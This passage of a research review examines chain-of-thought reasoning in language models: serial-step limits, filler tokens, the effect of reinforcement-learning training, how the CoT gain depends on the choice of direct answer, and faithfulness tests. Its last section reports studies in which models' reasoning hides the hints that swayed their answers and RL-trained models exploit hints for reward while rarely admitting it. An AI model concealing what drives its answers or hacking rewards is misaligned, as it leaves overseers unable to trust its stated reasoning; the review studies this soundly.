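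GSM8K's own solutions show how many calculations each problem takes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, with accuracy in percent:

| Calculations needed | Questions | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

Direct answers were right about half the time on problems of up to three calculations and much less often on longer ones, while accuracy with written reasoning fell only a few points. The longer problems therefore don't seem to have been simply harder to understand, because that should have lowered accuracy steeply with both methods. On the mathematics problems, the decline was similar but more gradual, from 45.5% to 15.4% for direct answers and from 88.3% to 82.7% with written reasoning.

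Memorized answers don't seem to explain the gain. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the calculations. Accuracy on direct answers fell by an average of 4.3 points, and the gain from writing out steps was still between 60 and 65 points.

The evidence for a limit on sequential steps is good, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The experiment requested direct answers and capped them at 32 tokens, rather than forcing an immediate answer, which would have been a better test. Thirty-two tokens can hold a short calculation, so a model that ignored the instruction might finish an easy problem but get cut off on a long one. Direct accuracy would then fall with the number of steps even if the network had no such limit. Kurtulush also acknowledges that the written condition gives the model more computation of every kind,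 and that the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results.

Complexity classes describe problems whose inputs can grow without limit, so the study's labels of "P-complete" for GSM8K and "TC⁰" for MMLU are harder to defend. A fixed set of questions with two to eight steps doesn't belong to either class in any useful sense. When another language model classified the questions one by one, the results also matched poorly with the study's labels for the type of computation in each benchmark. The counts of calculations in GSM8K are much better evidence than the labels.

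### Extra tokens with nothing in them

Filler tokens give a model more computation without letting it write down any results. The evaluator puts the same meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between every question and its answer. The network can use the extra positions to work on the question. But the text doesn't depend on what the network computes, so the network can't feed its results back into its first layer. The extra computation therefore runs in parallel, without adding sequential steps.

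If written reasoning helps because it stores intermediate results, filler should help only with work that the network can do in parallel. Wei and colleagues' row of dots didn't help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found that dots helped small transformers with problems such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, though the models needed special training to use them. This task suits filler because a network can check many triples at once.

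Newer models can benefit without it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Another was to work out an expression with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

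| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let evaluators write the start of the model's reply. Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have affected this result, and the same warning applies to GPT-5.5.

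The obvious explanation is that the models used the extra positions to compute, and some evidence supports this. In Qwen3-235B, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the answer to a counting task from the model's internal values at the filler positions. The classifier did better when the filler was a list of animals, which raised the model's accuracy a lot, than when the filler helped the model less. The positions therefore contained information about the answer, although the model may not have used it.

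Another experiment shows that extra computation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving information from any earlier text, including the question, and the filler still helped on multiplication without solved examples. The model couldn't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention.

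The type of filler also affected accuracy more than it would if only the number of positions mattered. For Qwen3-235B, the types that helped most without solved examples lowered accuracy when the prompt contained ten, and those that helped most with ten examples lowered it when there were none. In another Qwen model, lists of words reduced accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. A gain from filler is weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless the evaluator has ruled out such effects.

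Baherwani and colleagues point out that even the real gains are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. That fits the theory, since nested arithmetic requires computing results in sequence.

### Training a model to drop the steps

A model may need written steps only because it hasn't learned to do without them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tested this by training models on written solutions and gradually removing the steps, starting with the first, until the models had to answer immediately. Mistral 7B then scored over 50% on GSM8K without writing any steps. The much smaller GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers almost perfectly, which training on questions and answers alone had failed to teach it.

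The result is best read as evidence that the architecture allows more sequential work than the networks' earlier direct answers suggested. It doesn't show that the ability was there all along, because this training changed the weights. Before the training, written steps let the model do work that it couldn't do internally. Afterwards, it could do some of that work in one pass.

A large CoT gain doesn't by itself show whether the model could learn to answer without written steps. On a problem of five or six steps, the gain may come from a lack of practice at answering directly, which further training could fix. But if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no amount of training would be enough for a list of rearrangements that grows without limit.

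### What reasoning training adds

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at solving problems through written reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches them new abilities or whether the base model could already produce the successful reasoning. Both sides in this dispute let the model write out its reasoning when they test it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

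P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtook them with enough attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and that the trained models lost some of the rarer ones. But training a model on a stronger model's written solutions could add new abilities.

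However, one success in many attempts is a lenient standard. The answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain all of the correct answers. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

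Another reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least on tasks where the base model was weak, though a finite number of failures can't prove that the base model had no chance of solving those problems.

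*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that writing out steps reveals an existing ability. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that go with particular kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They then added those patterns to a base model's activity while it wrote, at the points where a reasoning model would have used them. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics problems, without changing the base model's weights and with interventions on only about 12% of the tokens.

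The base model evidently had most of the skills but did not use them at the right times. Still, checking a result at the right time is part of being able to reason, and in this experiment the reasoning model supplied that timing. If reliability is part of ability, as Harding and Sharadin argue, then raising the chance of success from 2% to 90% adds an ability, even if every solution was already possible.

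### Which tasks need the steps

None of the results on reasoning training suggest that base models can solve these problems in a single forward pass. The successful attempts contained written steps, as did Wang and Zhou's hidden solutions. So writing can reveal one ability and add another on the same problem. On GSM8K, the written steps show that the model can break a story into calculations and carry each one out, which its direct answer may not show at all. They also supply the intermediate results, which the model may be unable to keep track of without writing them down.

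Writing out steps neither reveals nor adds much ability on questions that mostly require recalling a fact. The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge suggest that direct answers already show most of what the models know, although the models may score high partly because they saw these widely published questions in training.

Writing most clearly adds an ability on long chains of easy steps in which each step depends on the last, such as following the list of rearrangements or tracing a long computer program by hand. On shorter chains, whether it adds one depends on the model. Without writing, Qwen3-235B got 11% of the nested arithmetic problems right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46%, and GPT-5.5 got almost all of them, so written steps would help Qwen much more than GPT-5.5 on these problems. An evaluator can find how many steps a particular model can do without writing by adding more easy steps and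 comparing forced answers with those given after written steps.

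## How much does written reasoning add, and compared with which direct answer?

The CoT gain is the score with written reasoning minus the score with direct answers, so it depends equally on both. Researchers have mostly studied which tasks and models benefit. They have good evidence that the gains are large in mathematics and small on most other tasks. The evidence on which models gain most is weaker, because many of the "direct" answers may have contained reasoning.

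### Where the gains fall

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers on the same model and dataset. On average, written reasoning added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks combined, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

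Researchers may be more likely to publish prompts that work, so the team's own tests are better evidence. They ran 14 models on 20 datasets, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
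| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The figure for mathematics is probably too low because it includes GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either method, about the same as guessing among four options. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% with written reasoning.

Even on MMLU, much of the gain came from mathematics. Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign supplied about 60% of the gain in the median model, and the share ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. The "as much as 95%" they report is near the top of that range. For GPT-4o, 10% of the questions had an equals sign and supplied 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained. This is a gain of about 23 points on those questions and 2 points on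 the rest.

About 40% of MMLU-Pro questions count as having an equals sign under the same test, which helps explain why GPT-4o gains so much more from written reasoning there than on MMLU. But an evaluator can't use the test to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, because the sign may appear only in the written reasoning.

The researchers also tested which part of solving a problem benefits from writing. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for mathematics was a short Python program. For the baker's problem, the plan would be little more than 6 * 14 − 19. The model then answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing, or the researchers ran the plan as a program. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Models needed to work through the steps to do well, as they would if writing helps mainly by storing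 intermediate results. Running the plan as a program usually worked better still, so a model's score with written reasoning can be well below its score with a calculator.

### Small gains and step-by-step prompts

When a model is already close to 100%, a gain of a few points can remove most of its remaining errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, rose from 83.9% to 87.3% with reasoning in tests by Sprague and colleagues. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar gain for GPT-5 on 1,037 LSAT questions, from 95.5% with its reasoning mode off to 98.8% with it on. Reasoning removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's errors and nearly three-quarters of GPT-5's. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with reasoning and 3 right only without it.

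Telling a model to think step by step has become less useful. A 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and others at the Wharton School, whose claims Ariel and colleagues reviewed, found that the instruction gave a small average benefit to models without special training in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and almost none to reasoning models. The instruction also made answers more variable, and models sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

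Many recent models in the Wharton tests wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so telling them to reason added little. The report mainly compared asking for reasoning with not asking for it, which is a sensible way to decide whether to include the instruction in a prompt. This comparison doesn't measure how much worse the models would do without any reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning itself had become less useful.

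### The same syllogisms, three methods

In most studies of the CoT gain, the model generates its answer both with and without CoT. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, also tried likelihood scoring on the same syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements about three groups. For example, if every baker is an artist and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. For 37 of the 64 combinations of statements, the right answer is "nothing follows". For instance, if some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists, there may be no artist who is a chemist.

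The researchers gave base models from Google's PaLM 2 family 1,920 such problems, and used three methods to find out what each model concluded:

- **Written reasoning.** The prompt listed eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows", and ended with an invitation to think step by step. Software searched the model's text for one of the listed conclusions, and the researchers took the one it found most often across many samples.
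- **Multiple-choice scoring.** They scored all nine options by mutual information, which measures how much the prompt raised each option's probability.
- **Valid-or-invalid scoring.** They showed the model one conclusion at a time and compared its scores for the words "valid" and "invalid". If no conclusion had more than a 50% chance of being valid, they recorded "nothing follows".

Written reasoning was the most accurate method on problems where a conclusion followed from the premises. The best model got about 75% of these right, compared with about 50% for people. When no conclusion followed, the models almost never said so in writing, so their accuracy was close to zero. Valid-or-invalid scoring was far more accurate on those problems. Multiple-choice scoring was much less accurate than both other methods.

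Eisape and colleagues based most of their analysis on written reasoning and on the 27 combinations that have a conclusion. A model that got 75% of those right and none of the other 37 would score only about 32% overall, so the choice of problems affects the result as much as the choice of method.

The model also had different tasks under the two more successful methods. With written reasoning, it had to reject eight conclusions and then write "nothing follows", all within 75 tokens. With valid-or-invalid scoring, it judged each of the eight conclusions separately, and the evaluator's rule supplied "nothing follows". The result is good evidence that written reasoning can miss something that probabilities show, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons better without writing, because the evaluator had also made the task easier.

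### Was the direct answer direct?

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons between a prompting method and direct answers. In 16 of them, the evaluator did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning before its direct answer. Some evaluators asked for the final answer alone, some showed examples with bare answers, and others just posed the question. Leaving the model free to reason probably did little harm in 2022, when models seldom wrote out their working unless a prompt encouraged it, but it is a more serious problem with models trained to reason. If a model reasons before its direct answer, the comparison understates how much reasoning adds, just as a drug trial understates a drug's effect when some of the control group take it.

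To measure the effect, they tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, on the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and on most of BIG-Bench Hard. Using 24 prompt templates, they had each model answer every question in three ways: with written reasoning, with a requested answer and with a forced answer. The forced answer had a limit of 16 tokens, so they called a requested answer long if it exceeded that limit.

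On average, the models' requested answers were long for 43% of the questions on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The rate varied widely between models. On GSM8K, some never gave a long answer and others always did.

A long answer may contain no reasoning, so another language model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for a step that the question had not supplied. Such a step appeared in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of short ones. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

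The long answers were also much more accurate than forced answers to the same questions. On MATH-500, long answers were right 38.0% of the time, forced answers 17.7%, and written reasoning 46.9%. Models were more likely to give long answers to harder questions, where direct answers are most likely to fail.

On GSM8K, small changes to the request had a large effect on how many requested answers were long. Nearly all were long when the prompt didn't mention working, and about a third were when it forbade working under any circumstances. Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whichever request the prompt contained, so a forced answer is a much more stable point of comparison.

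### Correcting the gain

If an evaluator knows how often a model gives long requested answers, a simple calculation can largely reconcile the two gains. Let C be accuracy with written reasoning, F accuracy on forced answers, R accuracy on requested answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as written reasoning and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

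R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F).

The right-hand side is the corrected gain. It estimates the gain over requested answers from the gain over forced ones.

Ariel and colleagues tried this on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off. On the MATH-500 problems, 79% of its requested answers were long. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested answers. Multiplying the 16.0 points by the 21% of requested answers that weren't long gives a corrected gain of about 3.4 points, so long answers explain most of the difference between the two gains.

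They also tested Qwen4-Max on a smaller sample of 100 questions from each benchmark. HotpotQA, the last benchmark in the table, requires a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Gains are in points.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
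| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On mathematics, one of the strongest models in the study reasoned in writing in most of its "direct" answers, so someone who saw only the gains over requested answers might think it hardly needed written reasoning.

### Which models gain most?

Models differ widely in how often they reason in their requested answers, so the choice of direct answer affects the order of the gains as well as their size. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from written reasoning. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8%.

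Two of the six larger models show how this happens. On GSM8K, written reasoning gained Llama 3.1 70B 38.8 points over its requested answers and Mistral Large 3 40.4, so the two seem to benefit about equally. Over forced answers, Mistral's gain was almost the same, at 40.6, but Llama's was 60.6. Llama's requested answers were long on 41% of the questions, and Mistral's on almost none.

The correction brought the two rankings closer together. On MATH-500, the number of pairs in a different order fell from 84 to 24, out of 406. On GSM8K it fell from 83 to 48.

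These reversals affect some well-known claims, including one by Kojima and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that larger models gain more from zero-shot CoT. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models, each made up of one developer's models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series with requested answers but in only four with forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced answers. The claim may be right for some tasks, but evaluators can't test it properly without controlling how the direct answer is obtained.

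Stronger models also appear to gain less from written reasoning when it is compared with requested answers instead of forced ones. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were 10 points more accurate than another's typically gained about 11 points more from written reasoning. With requested answers, the difference was only 0.3 points. On GSM8K, stronger models appeared to gain more against forced answers and less against requested ones, though neither trend was statistically clear by itself.

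The evidence was weaker when the researchers measured ability with an independent index that combines many benchmarks. Gains then rose with ability under both methods. The rise was less steep with requested answers, but this difference was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. Requested answers probably hide part of the gain in models that reason unprompted, but it is less certain how much this distorts the comparison between strong and weak models.

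Another possible explanation for the Wharton report's finding that older and smaller models benefit most is that newer models' comparison answers already included reasoning, so the instruction had less to add. The main finding by Sprague and colleagues is much less open to this problem, because they checked where answers began in the models' replies and found that direct answers began almost immediately on average. Ariel and colleagues also repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, where symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when measured against requested answers and 18.2 points more against forced ones.

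### When examples seem to make a model worse

The choice of direct answer can also reverse the apparent effect of another technique. Ariel and colleagues tested prompts with five solved examples that gave only the final answers. On GSM8K, these examples lowered average accuracy on requested answers by 5.7 points but raised it on forced answers by 2.9 points.

The examples apparently taught the models to give bare answers. The share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models lost most of the benefit of unrequested reasoning. Forced answers contained no reasoning to begin with, and the examples improved them a little. A researcher who used only requested answers could easily have concluded that the examples made the models worse at arithmetic.

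On BIG-Bench Hard, giving the models five examples appeared to raise the accuracy of their requested answers by 21.7 points. Most of that increase came from the models learning the required answer format. When the scorer also accepted correct answers in other formats, the increase was only 1.4 points.

These differences can affect which models a company chooses for written reasoning. Suppose it can afford written reasoning for a third of its models and will ask the others for the final answer alone. Choosing models by their gains over forced answers, instead of their gains over requested answers, would lose about 13 points per chosen model on MATH-500. The best possible choice gained 56 points. When a company doesn't know which kind of direct answer it will use, Ariel and colleagues suggest using each kind for half of the questions in its trial.

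### Problems with forced answers

Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply rules out written reasoning, but it can also change how the model behaves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote long replies when asked for a direct answer on MATH-500, so forcing the answer should have made little difference to its score. Yet it got 36.2% right when asked and 50.7% when forced. The opening may have made the expected kind of answer clearer, or the request may have lowered the model's accuracy, so neither figure is clearly its true accuracy without reasoning. Forcing could also lower some models' scores if the opening is unlike anything they would have written.

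Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so w is best treated as an upper limit on how often a model reasons. The correction assumes that long answers behave like written reasoning and that short ones behave like forced answers, and both assumptions hold only approximately. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction improved the ranking of models only when the scorer accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

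The correction failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had set aside to test their findings. Answers in this benchmark are often long names, so a reply of more than 16 tokens can be just the answer. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens missed most of the replies that did contain reasoning. Written reasoning also added very little, with a median gain of 1.6 points over requested answers and 0.7 over forced ones, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. Switching between the two kinds of direct answer still reversed 21% of model pairs, but we couldn't explain why.

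### When reasoning can't be switched off

Many models have a reasoning mode that users can turn off, but even with it off they often reason in the reply itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested three Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions with the mode off. A language model used as a judge classified 92% to 100% of their replies as containing reasoning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,100 tokens on average with the mode off and 11,400 with it on. Its accuracy rose from 24% to 63%, but this comparison doesn't show how much reasoning adds over a direct answer, because the model also reasoned with the mode off.

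The example prompt in that paper included the instruction to "reason step by step" even with the mode off. If the other prompts did too, the result shows that turning the mode off doesn't prevent reasoning, but not that the models reason against instructions.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, using six models and judging replies by their content as well as their length. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one step of reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions. Rewriting the same question to include possible answers made it easier for models to give the answer alone, so the difference between question formats didn't come only from benchmark difficulty.

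On open-ended questions, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of replies containing nothing else from almost zero to about 40%, across the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points. This fits the finding that requested answers that run long are much more accurate than forced ones, and suggests that the reasoning left in replies without these strict instructions had improved accuracy.

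The problem is worse for flagship models whose reasoning mode users can't turn off. Such a model may reason in a separate block before its visible reply, which can then be a single number. Counting only that reply's length would give a w of zero even though the model had reasoned at length. Evaluators may also be unable to force a direct answer, because some developers don't let them write the start of a reply. With Qwen4-Max, Ariel and colleagues could write the start of the reply and check that Alibaba had billed them for no reasoning tokens.

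Ariel and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a gain explain how they obtained the direct answer and how often it was long. For models with a separate reasoning block, evaluators should also report how many tokens the model used there, or say that they couldn't find out. They should include the exact wording of the request, since it can change w from a third to nearly everything. Reporting both accuracies as well as the difference would help readers recognize when a small gain removes most of a model's remaining errors.

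The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company deciding whether to add a step-by-step instruction to its prompts should compare the new prompts with its current ones, even if the model already writes some reasoning in response to the current ones. A researcher who wants to know how much a model depends on written reasoning needs forced answers, or some other check that the model wrote no reasoning.

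## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A large CoT gain shows that writing helped a model reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that the text describes how the network got there. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it describes that process, and researchers often assume that it does. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 on medical AI.

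Written reasoning can be useful without accurately describing how the writer reached the answer, and the reverse is also possible. A student who copies an answer from a neighbor may still write a sound proof beneath it, though the proof isn't how they got the answer. Another student may solve a problem mentally and then write down exactly the steps they took, which doesn't improve the answer.

### The first tests

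In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that some cues were patterns in where the correct options appeared in the solved examples, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned them and gave other reasons instead.

A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the test. If the question determined the reasoning and the reasoning alone determined the answer, similar reasoning should lead to the same answer, whatever cue the prompt contains. Instead, the answer changed with the cue. This shows that the written reasoning left out a cause of the answer, but not how that cause worked. The cue might affect the answer directly, or it might tilt the reasoning towards the suggested option without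 being mentioned.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed too. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

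One question says that 30% of a population own at least one television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. The model was clearly using its written reasoning, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that text, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

To summarize each test, they plotted how often the altered chains led to the same answer as the originals, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the changes never affected the answer. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percent:

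| Benchmark | Area, reasoning cut off | Area, mistake added | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but almost never on ARC-Easy. On LogiQA, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning even though it raised accuracy by only one point. The accuracy gain from written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much the reasoning influences the answer.

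Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the beginning of each chain of reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit of the reasoning probably didn't come from information hidden in the exact wording.

Larger models depended less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight benchmarks, writing out reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning, but the test measures only whether the answer depends on the text. A direct test of faithfulness would need an independent way to find out what the network was doing, and they acknowledge that they had none.

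### Do models admit to using a hint?

Chen and colleagues applied Turpin's idea to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU and GPQA and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

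Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model answered first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored that option or a tag that appeared to contain the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this. There were 10,276 such switches, though a few may have been due to chance.

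The rates depend heavily on the judge. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, with a more lenient method that first searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. These are the percentages of influenced answers that each method counted as faithful:

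| Model | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. The methods differed most on hints about a professor's opinion, where the lenient method counted 97.3% of answers as faithful and the strict one 53.9%. Reasoning that noted the opinion and then argued for the same option on other grounds could pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judging was broader, and the model may have changed. Because the results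 depend on how faithfulness is measured, none of these figures is a definitive measure of a model's faithfulness.

A model's final reply can be less informative than its reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out. This distinction is fair, so hint tests can't show that the written steps played no part. But the hint changed the answer in these cases, so someone reading the reasoning to learn why the model chose a wrong option would miss the main cause.

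### Following the probability of the answer

The two ways of measuring a model can also work together. An evaluator can let the model write its reasoning, cut it off at successive points, and read the probability of the final answer each time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, write this as

cᵢ = P(A | x, r₁, …, rᵢ),

where x is the question, r₁ to rᵢ are the first i steps of the reasoning, and A is the answer the model gave at the end.

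Here are two invented curves, one for the baker's problem, where the answer is 65, and one for a question about the capital of Australia. For the second question, the model writes that Sydney is the largest city, that parliament sits in Canberra, and that Canberra is therefore the capital.

| Reasoning so far | P(Canberra) | Reasoning so far | P(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | None | 0.11 |
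| Sydney is the largest city. | 0.95 | There are 6 trays of 14 rolls. | 0.12 |
| Parliament sits in Canberra. | 0.97 | 6 × 14 = 84. | 0.90 |
| So the capital is Canberra. | 0.98 | 84 − 19 = 65. | 0.99 |

The curve for Canberra is flat, so the model could have given the same answer without writing anything. The curve for the baker rises sharply once the model has written down 84, which suggests that it needed that result. But neither curve shows whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The model may have recalled the location of parliament before it wrote a word, so the text could be accurate even though it had no effect on the answer.

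Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how often models changed their initial answer after reasoning. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where reasoning adds little accuracy. Distilled models, which developers train on the written solutions of a stronger reasoning model, changed their answer 65% of the time. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did so 25% of the time, and models trained to reason with reinforcement learning 24%. The probability that distilled models gave their final answer often rose steeply near the end of the reasoning. For instruction-tuned models, it mostly stayed flat except on hard science questions.

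They then combined the curves with a hint test. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose during reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning helped produce the answer but left out what had prompted it. In QwQ-32B, the hinted answer was likely from the start even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Whether reasoning influences the answer and whether it is faithful therefore need separate tests.

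A rising probability for the final answer isn't a sign of good reasoning either. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a model that answers mathematics questions about images, this probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Answers that settle early

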